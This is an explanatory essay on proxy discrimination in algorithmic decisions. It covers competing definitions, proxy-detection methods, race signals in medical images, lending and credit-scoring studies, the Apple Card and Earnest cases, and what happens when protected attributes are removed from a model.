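People who accuse a model of proxy discrimination may be making any of three separate claims: that its inputs could reveal the protected attribute, that the model uses this information, or that using it is wrong. A photo of a face usually reveals skin color, for example, but *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) notes that not every application of face recognition uses this to disadvantage a racial group.

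Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, use a lending example that shows how hard it is to tell these claims apart. In a simplified version, a city has four zip codes with equal numbers of applicants. Everyone in A and B is white, and everyone in C and D is Black. In each zip code, half the applicants are keen to get a loan and half are not. The lender does not use race as an input, and it could adopt any of three rules:

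- **Redlining:** Approve everyone in A and B, and refuse everyone in C and D.
- **Suburbs:** Approve everyone in A and C, which are suburbs, and refuse everyone in B and D.
- **Masked:** In A and B, approve only keen applicants. In C and D, approve only applicants who are not keen.

| | Redlining | Suburbs | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zip code reveals race | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval rates differ by race | Yes | No | No |
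| A step equivalent to race affects decisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changing everyone's zip code changes the approval rate | Yes | Yes | No |

Some writers call any input correlated with race a proxy, and by that standard all three rules use one. Comparing approval rates detects only redlining. It misses the masked rule, which approves half the applicants of each race but offers loans to the Black applicants least likely to want them.

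Under Datta and colleagues' definition, a model uses a proxy when one of its intermediate calculations affects the decision, and the result of that calculation and the protected attribute each predict the other. Redlining and the masked rule both check whether the applicant lives in A or B, which in this city is the same as checking whether the applicant is white. The suburbs rule checks whether the applicant lives in A or C, which has nothing to do with race.

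The definition requires prediction to work in both directions. Without this requirement, it would cover almost every model, since a large set of inputs taken together will usually predict race. But the requirement can also give odd results, as in Tschantz's example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. A person's locker number reveals their sex, but their sex does not reveal the number, so the number is not a proxy under this definition. The locker room is a proxy, even though anyone can work it out from the number.

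Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy by cause and effect. It is something that the protected attribute influences and that the analyst has decided should not affect the prediction. If *R* is the prediction and *P* is the proxy, a model is free of proxy discrimination when

P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′)) for all values *p* and *p*′

Here "do" means changing the proxy while leaving its causes alone, like moving everyone to another zip code without changing their race. If race affects where people live and the analyst labels zip code a proxy, the suburbs rule violates this condition, because moving everyone from A to B would reduce the approval rate from 100% to zero. The masked rule satisfies it, because half the applicants would get loans whichever zip code everyone was moved to. But the result depends on which variable the analyst labels a proxy. An analyst who chose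 the zip code's racial makeup instead would find no discrimination in the suburbs rule.

Another definition, which Weerts and colleagues attribute to the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, limits proxy discrimination to cases where an input predicts the outcome because the protected attribute is itself a cause of that outcome, directly or through something the model cannot observe. In the earlier example, the area predicts past approvals only because it reveals the group, so using it would be proxy discrimination. If a lender instead used the area because a factory closure had made people in the south more likely to default, that would not be proxy discrimination, but it could still put Group 2 at a disadvantage that needs justifying.

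### When is using a proxy wrong?

These definitions don't settle whether the use is wrong. Tschantz gives the example of a doctor who uses a genetic test for the sickle cell trait to predict sickle cell anemia. The test result is correlated with race and affects the prediction, and positive predictions are more common in some races than others. Yet it would be strange to call this discrimination, because the test concerns the disease itself.

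Datta and colleagues let a human judge decide whether a proxy is acceptable, and the judge might allow one that a business needs. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two starting points for that judge. A skeptic suspects every causal path from the protected attribute to the classifier's decision unless it passes through an acceptable variable. A more benevolent judge accepts every path unless it passes through a variable labeled a proxy.

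The difference matters in the case of the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a lower share of female applicants than of male applicants. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and their admission rate was slightly higher than men's after adjusting for this. Someone who considers choice of department a legitimate influence sees no discrimination in these figures, but a skeptic might ask why women and men applied to different departments. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that such disputes cannot in general be settled with data on groups, inputs, outcomes and predictions, because different causal explanations can produce identical data.

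Tschantz reviews several reasons for objecting to proxies that nobody chose deliberately. One is that they can produce the outcomes that a ban on using the attribute was meant to prevent. Another is that companies should not do indirectly what the law forbids them to do directly. Some legal scholars argue, however, that such bans are partly meant to stop the open use of race from reinforcing negative attitudes, and that a hidden proxy might not reinforce them. That defense becomes weaker once somebody discovers the proxy. Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination covers all these concerns, and that attempts to eliminate it as such will either define it too narrowly or forbid almost all classification.

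### Finding proxies in a model

One way to find out why a model uses an input is to retrain it with the protected attribute included. In the north and south example, the new model would ignore the area, because people in the same group had the same chance of approval wherever they lived. The original model therefore used the area only as a proxy for the group. This test is less reliable when inputs carry much of the same information, because some training methods split the weight between two equally informative inputs.

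Datta and colleagues search the model's code instead. Their algorithm measures how strongly the result of each intermediate calculation is associated with the protected attribute. It then replaces each result with a randomly chosen person's and measures how often the decision changes. Under the masked rule, replacing the answer to "Does this applicant live in A or B?" would change the decision half the time. The algorithm flags a calculation if both measures exceed chosen limits. An auditor needs access to the code and to data on the protected attribute.

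Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, look for proxies in the explanation of a single decision. Each explanation is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision. In an example based on German credit data, a model rates a man called Yahya a good risk. The explanation consists of five facts, including that he is single and wants the loan for a car. Gender is not one of them, but the data contain no single women who wanted a loan for a car, so the explanation fits only men. The method can catch harmless-looking inputs that together act as a proxy, but its results depend on which combinations occur in the data. Single women do buy cars, so this link is probably an accident of the dataset.

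Sharma's test looks for proxies that averages miss. It flags an input if the share of people from a group reaches a threshold anywhere in the input's range. If *π* is the group's share of the population and *B* is the strength of evidence the auditor requires, the threshold is

*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

With *B* set to 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A single threshold of 95% would make proxies for small groups much harder to detect. In one simulation, 1% of people had a particular value of an input, and 92% of those people belonged to the group. The correlation between the input and group membership was only 0.19, so a check for high correlation could easily have missed it.

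Sharma's test examines one input at a time, so all 21 questions in the earlier example would pass. Each answer raises the probability that a person belongs to a group from 50% to only 60%, far below the 95% threshold. The organization also chooses *B*, so a lender that wants to keep its inputs can set *B* high.

### Images with no race column

Medical images, unlike a table of loan applications, have no column for a protected attribute that a developer could delete. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. The networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, and 0.81 on mammograms.

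The researchers tested whether other differences between patients explained the result. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density with 0.54. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks still recognized race after the researchers removed the brightest parts of the X-rays, which mainly show bone. They also recognized it when the images were filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell the images were X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of an image was almost as informative as the whole. A developer who wanted to delete race from these images would not know what to remove.

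Models trained for other purposes also learn protected attributes. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, which was trained on X-rays and their reports without race labels. A simple classifier identified Black patients from CheXzero's internal representation of 480 X-rays with an AUC of 0.78, while three experienced radiologists did little better than guess. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models trained to detect disease in eye and skin images also encode age, race and sex.

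The finding holds less well for some kinds of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models that predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos but were much less accurate for race, especially at other hospitals. The experiments suggest that these models predicted race from other characteristics that differed between the racial groups. In chest X-rays, however, disease alone does not seem to explain the racial signal. *SHORTKIT-ML* reports that some of the signal remains among patients with the same diagnosis, although only about a third of the informative detection methods found it.

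Gichoya and colleagues suggested that models use their ability to recognize race in ways that produce different outcomes for different groups, but did not test this. Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero missed disease more often in Black patients and suggested that its encoding of race might be the reason.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether classifiers use the attributes they can recover. From the numbers that six models produced from chest X-rays, the researchers removed the part that a linear formula could use to predict a given attribute. They then measured how much worse a linear classifier became at detecting ten findings, such as pneumonia. Race was easy to recover, with an AUC of 0.83, but removing it reduced the AUC for the findings by an average of 0.0015. Heart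 failure was harder to recover, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it reduced the AUC for the findings by 0.018, about 12 times as much.

Race could therefore be present in the images without contributing much to a diagnosis. The difference in AUC between racial groups averaged 0.069, and removing race together with related heart conditions did not reduce it. CheXzero showed the same pattern, which weakens the argument that it makes errors because it encodes race. But the method removed only linearly encoded information, and a more flexible model could still recover race from what was left with an AUC of 0.91. A diagnostic system that uses the remaining information nonlinearly might depend on race more than these results suggest.

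### Dialect in language models

Written text can also reveal a person's background through grammar and word choice, even if the person never mentions it. Sharma cites a 2024 study in which Hofmann and colleagues found that language models assigned systematically worse outcomes to speakers of African American English in hypothetical decisions, on the basis of dialect alone. This is evidence that the models both recovered the information and used it. Kondapally and colleagues, whom Sharma also cites, found that the bias increased when a model compared texts in different dialects side by side. An employer who asks a model to rank several cover letters would be asking for that kind of comparison.

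Sharma suggests screening text for signs of group membership and rewriting it in a standard dialect before the language model reads it. This would be like adjusting a proxy in a table. But researchers have not extensively tested how well such rewriting preserves meaning, and a mistake could change what an applicant said about their work or finances.

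## What happens in lending when models cannot see race or sex?

US lenders exclude race and sex from their credit models to comply with fair lending law, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. Lending therefore offers a great deal of evidence about how models without these attributes work in practice.

The evidence supports claims of different strength, which people often confuse. One is that a disparity exists, for instance that Black borrowers pay higher interest rates than white borrowers. A stronger claim is that a proxy effect causes the disparity, meaning that an input helps the model mainly because of what it reveals about race or sex. The claim that matters most in a dispute is that the disparity does unjustified harm. In US lending law, this has usually meant that differences in creditworthiness do not explain the disparity.

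### From repayment records to a price

A lender can use a model trained on repayment records to set prices as well as to approve or refuse applicants. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) consider mortgage prices based on the predicted probability of default.

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults, and wants to earn 5% on average. If *d* is the probability of default, the interest rate *i* has to satisfy

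(1 − *d*)(1 + *i*) = 1.05

The rate is 7.1% for a borrower with a 2% chance of default, 10.5% at 5% and 16.7% at 10%. An error in *d* therefore changes the rate. If the model predicts 5% for two borrowers whose true risks are 4% and 6%, both pay 10.5%. The first pays too much for the risk and the second too little, so the lender earns an average of 6.1% on borrowers like the first and 3.9% on borrowers like the second.

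Actual loan prices depend on more than default risk. Gillis (2022) notes in *The Input Fallacy* that loan officers traditionally helped set the final terms of a mortgage and often had an incentive to make it more expensive. Fees also add to the cost. Many online lenders no longer use loan officers, but they still have other reasons to charge one borrower more than another.

Ordinary financial inputs can disadvantage a group in two ways, which Gillis calls "biased world" and "biased measurement". An example of a biased world is employers paying women less for the same work, which affects loan prices even if the lender records income correctly. Biased measurement occurs when the record is a poor guide to what the lender wants to know. Credit scores have traditionally counted mortgage payments but not rent, so paying rent on time for 20 years may do little to raise someone's score. Both can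 affect the same input. A woman's recorded income might be low both because of pay discrimination and because the lender's definition of income leaves out regular support from relatives.

Income, debt and credit scores can also act as proxies for race or sex, and it is hard to tell how much of their effect comes from this rather than from the applicant's finances.

### Is the information still in the data?

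Gillis simulated a lender using about 3,000 mortgage applications made in Boston in 1990, with around 40 facts about each loan and borrower. The data recorded which applications lenders had approved but not who repaid, so Gillis estimated how likely lenders were to reject each application, scaled the estimates to match real default rates, and used them to simulate defaults. Gillis then trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, on 2,000 simulated borrowers and used it to predict the default risk of 2,000 others.

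Without race as an input, the predicted risk was still generally higher for minority applicants than for white ones. Also removing the ten inputs most correlated with race narrowed the gap between the groups' median predictions but did not close it. The remaining inputs predicted other protected attributes well, with an AUC of 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.90 for whether the applicant was married.

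The simulation shows that a disparity can survive the removal of race and that credit data can reveal protected attributes, but it is weaker evidence of a proxy effect. Gillis left race out of the model that generated the defaults, so two simulated borrowers who matched on everything else had the same risk whatever their race. Inferring who was Black would therefore have done little to improve the predictions of an algorithm that had all the other inputs. Most of the gap must have come from differences in finances and in the loans people wanted. The simulation also cannot show whether higher prices for minority applicants would be justified, because its defaults are modeled on the decisions of loan officers in 1990, who may have discriminated.

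In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (January 2026), Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari audited a much-studied set of 30,000 credit card records from Taiwan for traces of gender. They trained two types of model to predict default, using three ways of dealing with the shortage of defaults in the data, and inputs with or without personal details such as age and marital status. They then trained other models to predict gender from the same inputs.

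The best of these reached an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Age and marital status helped most, but purely financial inputs also carried information about gender, especially credit limit and most recent bill.

The results of Navya and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that the credit models learn to discriminate through these proxies. By the standard measures, the models treated men and women almost equally, with a ratio of selection rates close to 1 and differences in error rates close to zero. Age contributed more to the predictions for women than to those for men. But a model without gender as an input gives the same prediction to a man and a woman whose other inputs match, so this difference could arise simply because the ages of the men and women in the data differ.

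The audit therefore found a modest proxy signal for gender, but no disparity in outcomes and no evidence of harm. It covers one dataset from one country, and a lender elsewhere might have inputs that reveal much more or much less about gender.

### Who gains from a more flexible model?

Lenders have been replacing simple formulas with machine learning, which can find more complicated patterns. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, examined who would benefit if mortgage lenders made this change. They compared a traditional model's predictions of default with those of machine learning, using records of nearly 10 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They counted borrowers as in default if they fell at least 90 days behind on payments within three years.

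The new model was less likely to lower the predicted risk of Black and Hispanic borrowers than that of other borrowers. When the researchers used the predictions in a model of a competitive mortgage market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between groups and within them.

One possible explanation is that a more powerful model is better at predicting a borrower's race from other inputs, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. The other is that it is more flexible and fits the true relationship between finances and default more closely. To see how flexibility alone can widen a gap, suppose a lender has 200 borrowers from Group 1 and 100 from Group 2, and knows only how much debt each borrower has.

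| Debt | Group 1 | Group 2 | True default rate | Prediction of a straight-line model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 40 | 2% | 1% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 4% | 6% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 12% | 11% |

The straight-line model's predicted risk rises by the same amount at each step, so it overestimates the risk of people with medium debt and underestimates everyone else's. A flexible model can match the true rates. Switching to it lowers the average predicted risk in Group 1 from 5.75% to 5.4% and raises it in Group 2 from 6.5% to 7.2%. The gap more than doubles, even though people with the same debt have the same risk in both groups and inferring group membership would not improve the model's predictions.

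Fuster and colleagues also added race to the traditional model to separate the two explanations in the mortgage data. If machine learning's advantage came from inferring race, this addition should have given the traditional model much of the same advantage. It did not, and they attribute the changes primarily to flexibility.

Their study is evidence of a disparity in which proxy effects play only a small part. It doesn't show that the disparity is unjustified, because the flexible model predicted default more accurately. Borrowers whose rates went up would often have been paying too little for their risk. But if the inputs already reflect discrimination, a model that uses them better could also carry more of that discrimination into loan prices. Gillis raises this concern about lending algorithms generally, but also sees a benefit, since better predictions can identify good borrowers whom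 lenders used to turn away.

The results concern predictions and a simulated market, not rates that lenders charged, and they cover only loans that lenders had approved.

### What borrowers with similar risk actually pay

In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues examined interest rates on real mortgages. Researchers who compare rates by race have to rule out differences in risk, but they usually can't see everything the lender knew. This study avoided that problem by using loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which absorb the loss if a borrower defaults. In return, the two companies charge the lender a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of the fee table cost the lender the same in credit risk, so a difference between their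 rates needs another explanation.

Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues estimate the cost at more than $450 million a year across these mortgages and ones insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The gap at online lenders was about as large as at others on guaranteed loans and smaller on some of the federally insured loans, so taking the loan officer out of the process evidently didn't remove the disparity.

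A lender could produce such a gap without using race or intending to discriminate, for example by charging more in places where people have fewer lenders to choose from or compare fewer offers. The gap would still be hard to defend, because default risk would not explain it. Coots and colleagues, including Robert Bartlett, point out that US courts have rejected "market forces" as a justification for unequal loan prices.

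This is stronger evidence of unjustified harm than a difference in predicted risk, but other economists have disputed how much harm can be inferred from the rates. Borrowers can pay an upfront charge, called discount points, to get a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, studied rates, points and fees on federally insured loans. They also found racial gaps in interest rates, but differences in points offset them. Minority and white borrowers had the same options for rates and points but chose different combinations, perhaps because some had less cash available upfront. The two studies don't cover exactly the same loans, so the second doesn't refute the first, but it does show that a gap in interest rates can exaggerate the gap in what borrowers pay overall.

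### When a blind model misjudges risk

If a lender's model doesn't use race, an auditor who adjusts for risk using every input to the model will find no remaining effect of race on price, because applicants with identical inputs get identical prices. This would be true even if the model misjudged a whole group's risk. If the auditor leaves out some inputs, any remaining effect of race might come from those.

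Coots and colleagues avoided this by comparing profits. They studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. The platform approves and prices loans automatically, without using race or sex. If it judges risk correctly, it should earn roughly its target return on each group's loans. An unusually high return on one group's loans suggests that the platform overestimated that group's risk and charged too much, as with the first of the two borrowers who paid 10.5%.

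Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1%, and loans to men returned 8.3%. Black borrowers and men got favorable prices relative to their actual risk, while women paid more than their risk warranted.

Comparing default rates would have been simpler but less informative. If a lender estimated every applicant's risk perfectly and approved everyone below 10%, most approved applicants in one group might have a risk of 2% and most in another a risk of 8%. The second group would then default about four times as often, even though the lender applied the same standard to both. Comparing profits is less vulnerable to this problem because the interest rate should already reflect each borrower's risk.

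The researchers considered several other explanations for the unequal profits. The platform deliberately aims for higher returns on riskier loans, but its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. The same gaps also appeared when the researchers estimated what would have happened if everyone had accepted the first offer, which suggests that the gaps did not arise because these borrowers were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers.

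The most likely cause is poor calibration. The platform would not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same inputs, which excluded race and sex. It was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but it clearly underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's own model appeared to make the same errors, since at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers and women defaulted less often than men.

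When the researchers added race and sex to their model, the calibration errors disappeared. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that looked only at overall predictive performance would have had little reason to suspect a problem. But approval rates would have fallen by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and risen by 1.5 points for women, and average interest rates would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers. US law would not allow a lender to use a model that includes race or sex.

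The errors arose because the permitted inputs did not fully make up for the missing attributes, which is nearly the opposite of a proxy effect. Nobody knows exactly what information was missing, but one suggestion is whether friends and relatives can help a borrower through a bad month, which a credit file doesn't show. Overcharging women relative to their risk looks like unjustified harm, at least by the standard that only creditworthiness can justify a difference in price. Leaving out race helped Black borrowers, but the platform still rated them as riskier than average and aimed for higher returns from them.

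These results come from a single platform. Race had to be inferred from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names, so the study may understate the racial gaps. The test also does not cover approvals, so a lender could pass it after rejecting half its creditworthy Black applicants at random, as long as it priced the remaining loans correctly.

### Credit records that are noisier for some groups

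A model can be well calibrated for every group and still be much less informative about one of them. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that widely used US credit scores are noisier indicators of default risk for minority and low-income borrowers. They traced this mainly to the contents of credit reports rather than to the scoring formulas or the ban on using protected attributes. Many of these borrowers have "thin" files, which record few past loans. This explanation fits the tiny gain in AUC that Coots and colleagues found when they added race and sex.

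The effect on lending can be large. Suppose two groups each have 200 applicants, and 150 in each would repay. Group 1 has detailed credit files and Group 2 has thin ones.

| | Estimated chance of repaying | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, better files | 95% | 100 | 95 |
| Group 1, worse files | 55% | 100 | 55 |
| Group 2, better files | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Group 2, worse files | 70% | 100 | 70 |

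The scores are calibrated in both groups, the groups are equally creditworthy, and no proxy is involved. But if the lender requires an 82% chance of repayment, it approves 100 people from Group 1 and nobody from Group 2. The thin files don't contain enough information to give anyone a score above the threshold, so the lender rejects all 150 people in Group 2 who would have repaid.

Lowering the threshold to 65% reverses the result, and the lender approves everyone in Group 2 but only half of Group 1. Noise pulls estimates toward the group's average, so it hurts a group when lenders require more than that average and helps it when they require less. People with thin credit files therefore stand to lose the most when lenders are strict.

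Using a model of the US mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimated that making credit scores equally precise for all groups would cut disparities in approval rates by about half. Nobody has tested this experimentally, but the estimate suggests that much of the disparity arises because lenders can't identify some creditworthy people. Those people are harmed even if each lender makes the best use of the records it has.

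Credit records can be too short, out of date or wrong. Gillis cites a federal estimate that in 2010 about 19 million American adults had credit files that a commercial model could not score. Roughly half had too little history, and the rest had nothing recent. In a government study, 21% of consumers had a confirmed error in at least one of their three credit reports. If errors are more common in one group's files, that group's scores will be less reliable even when the files are long.

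Additional data could help. Gillis cites a 2019 study by FinRegLab, a research organization, which found that records of money entering and leaving applicants' accounts generally predicted default about as well as traditional credit scores and were consistently useful across demographic groups. Such records might let a lender recognize a reliable tenant whose rent payments had never counted. But they could also reveal more about age, sex or ethnicity, and some would reflect earlier discrimination. Gillis argues that regulators should test a model's results, because nobody can tell from the list of inputs whether new data will widen or narrow a gap between groups.

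### Language models as loan assessors

Large language models can recommend a decision on a loan application without any training on a lender's repayment records. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) tested these recommendations in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They took real mortgage applications, changed the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked models from several companies whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

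The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical applications. The gaps were largest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans. With the main model, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. Adding an instruction to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

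Because only race differed, nothing about an applicant's finances could explain the disparity. The researchers included race in the information they gave the models, so the disparity came from direct use of a protected attribute rather than a proxy effect. A lender could prevent this direct use by leaving race out, but an application might still contain clues such as a name, a college or a writing style. The experiment involved no real borrowers, and companies have since replaced the models it tested. A lender can't assume that a newer model has the same gap or that a one-line instruction will fix it.

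### Apple Card and the twentyfold difference

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's. He wrote that they filed joint tax returns and that her credit score was better than his. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar experience. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, said that it did not consider sex, but many people still suspected that its algorithm used a proxy for sex.

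In its 2021 *Report on Apple Card Investigation*, the New York State Department of Financial Services analyzed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. Women and men with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes.

Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records. One may have a mortgage and several cards in their own name, while the other mostly uses a card on their spouse's account. Many who complained had assumed the bank would treat a couple's finances as shared. The department did criticize Goldman Sachs for poor customer service and a lack of transparency that left applicants unable to find out why they got their credit limits.

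Hansson's complaint established a striking disparity between two people, but it could not show how the bank treated women in general. The investigation could, but its finding is also limited because it compared people with similar credit records. If wives are more likely than husbands to have built their credit history on a spouse's account, a bank can treat identical records the same way and still give women lower limits. That would be biased measurement in Gillis's sense, and it can be legal.

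### Earnest and the default rates of colleges

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing student loans had used the cohort default rate of the applicant's college, which is the share of its former students who default on federal loans within a few years of starting repayment. She said this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or to get worse terms. She also alleged that the company had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and had failed to test its models for unfair results. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and oversee them more closely.

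A college's default rate measures how other people repaid their loans, although it can seem easy to defend as an input because it measures default. Two applicants with the same income, debts and payment history could get different scores because their former classmates repaid at different rates. The rate also includes dropouts, who tend to have more trouble repaying, whereas people who refinance student loans are usually graduates with jobs. Black and Hispanic students are more likely to attend colleges with high default rates, so the input also carries information about race and ethnicity.

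This makes the allegation plausible, but no court ruled on it. Showing unjustified harm would require knowing whether the college's default rate still predicted repayment among Earnest's applicants after accounting for their own finances, and whether a less harmful input would have worked as well. The lender had no good reason to use the rate if it added nothing to the prediction, but if it added a lot, the dispute would be about how far a lender may judge borrowers by the people they went to college with.

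## Does removing a protected attribute help or harm the disadvantaged group?

On the online loan platform that Coots and colleagues audited, leaving out race and sex helped Black borrowers and hurt women. Removal can have opposite effects because a model that can't distinguish two groups gives both an average of their rates.

### Averaging two groups

Suppose 1,000 people with short credit histories apply for a loan, and nothing else in their applications distinguishes them. Of these, 900 belong to Group 1, whose members repay 60% of the time, and 100 belong to Group 2, whose members repay 80% of the time. Group 2 might be recent immigrants who repaid loans for years in countries whose records the lender can't see. An attribute-blind model predicts the same chance of repayment for everyone:

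0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 80% = 62%

If the lender requires a 70% chance of repayment, it refuses everyone, including 80 people in Group 2 who would have repaid. A model that used group membership would predict 80% for Group 2, and the lender would approve all 100 people in that group. Leaving out group membership also reduces the lender's profit. A 70% cutoff makes sense if a default costs 7/3 times as much as a repaid loan earns, and in that case lending to Group 2 would have earned about as much as 33 repaid loans with no defaults.

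With a cutoff of 61%, removing the attribute helps Group 1 instead. The model without it approves everyone, while a model that used it would refuse all 900 members of Group 1, including the 540 who would have repaid.

In general, if Group 1 makes up a share *q* of the people with certain inputs, and the two groups repay at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, removing the attribute changes the predictions by

Group 1: (1 − *q*)(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

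Group 2: *q*(*p*₁ − *p*₂)

In this example, the change is a rise of 2 percentage points for Group 1 and a fall of 18 for Group 2. Removing the attribute therefore hurts people whose group does better than their other inputs suggest and helps people whose group does worse. The effect is larger for whichever group is less common among people with those inputs.

### Admissions, loans and hiring

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that blinding an algorithm to race can hurt the people it is meant to protect. They tested this with data from a national survey of US students who entered eighth grade in 1988. They used high school records to predict which of 4,274 white and 469 Black students would have a college grade point average below 2.75, then simulated admissions based on these predictions.

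*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) compares three admissions models when 14% of the students each admits have low grades. Black students made up 7% of those admitted by a race-blind model, 11% with a model that adjusted the high school inputs to have the same average for both races, and 19% with a model that used race. The race-blind model admitted the lowest share of Black students because test scores and other inputs predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. It rated some Black students as very likely to get low grades when they were among the least likely.

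The simulated university could also rank Black and white applicants separately and decide how many to admit from each list. The experiment therefore shows that a university seeking a diverse class could use race to find stronger Black applicants, but not that a university with one cutoff for everybody would admit more Black applicants by using race. This fits the main argument of *Algorithmic Fairness*, that concern for equity should change how people use a prediction, for instance by setting different thresholds, and not the prediction itself. US universities now have little legal room to set different thresholds by race, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

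*Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) measures how arbitrary rankings of college applicants are by retraining models on different random samples of the same data and comparing each applicant's rank across models. Removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants. But the rankings were unstable under every policy, and at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%.

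*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a global online lender to simulate different legal rules for consumer lending. In the simulations, banning the use of gender, as the US does, substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced profits. The Smith School of Business's *AI Bias* reports that the data covered more than 300,000 borrowers and that, in one simulation, letting the model use gender cut women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged.

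Women in these data were more creditworthy than otherwise similar men, but men tended to look better on other inputs, such as work experience. Most borrowers were men, so training favored patterns that fit men. Removing gender also affected which other inputs the machine learning models used, because some inputs were informative only when combined with gender.

The 30% reduction in rejections may be closer than it looks to the effect that Coots and colleagues found, where adding race and sex to the model would have raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points. If a lender rejects 5% of women, cutting those rejections by 30% raises the approval rate by the same 1.5 points.

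Reid and O’Callaghan, in *Ignorance isn’t bliss*, demonstrate the problem with invented job applicants. About two-thirds were men, and the employer had hired roughly 20% of all applicants. A model that used experience and gender to predict who was hired was 77% accurate, and women made up 27% of the people it selected. Without gender, accuracy fell to 74% and women's share fell to 17%. (Rejecting everyone would have been about 80% accurate, so accuracy is a poor guide to either model's usefulness.)

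The researchers built the data so that many suitable women had less experience than suitable men. The model that used gender compensated for this by lowering men's scores. The model without gender gave men and women the same credit for the same experience, so it underrated women. The simulation shows that removing a protected attribute can harm the disadvantaged group, but not how often this happens. Reid and O’Callaghan say that the effect varies and that removal sometimes makes outcomes more equal.

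### Sex and the risk of reoffending

Men reoffend more often than women, so a risk score that ignores sex tends to overestimate women's risk. Suppose 800 men and 200 women have similar criminal records, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women would reoffend. A model that ignores sex predicts 46% for everyone, which is 16 points too high for the women and 4 points too low for the men.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant objected that the trial judge had seen a risk score that took his sex into account. The score came from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The state replied that a gender-neutral tool would be inaccurate for both men and women. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed, reasoning that if including sex makes a score more accurate, its inclusion benefits courts and defendants and does not serve a discriminatory purpose.

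That reasoning is persuasive for women, because a score that ignores sex would make them look more dangerous. It is less reassuring for a man whose score rises because of how other men behave, since he gains nothing from the improvement in average accuracy.

The decision also left open the main constitutional question, whether the score violated the right to equal protection. Loomis cited a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. Oklahoma had offered statistics about young men's drinking, but the Supreme Court refused to let generalizations about groups override the right to equal protection. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court considered only whether the score had denied him due process.

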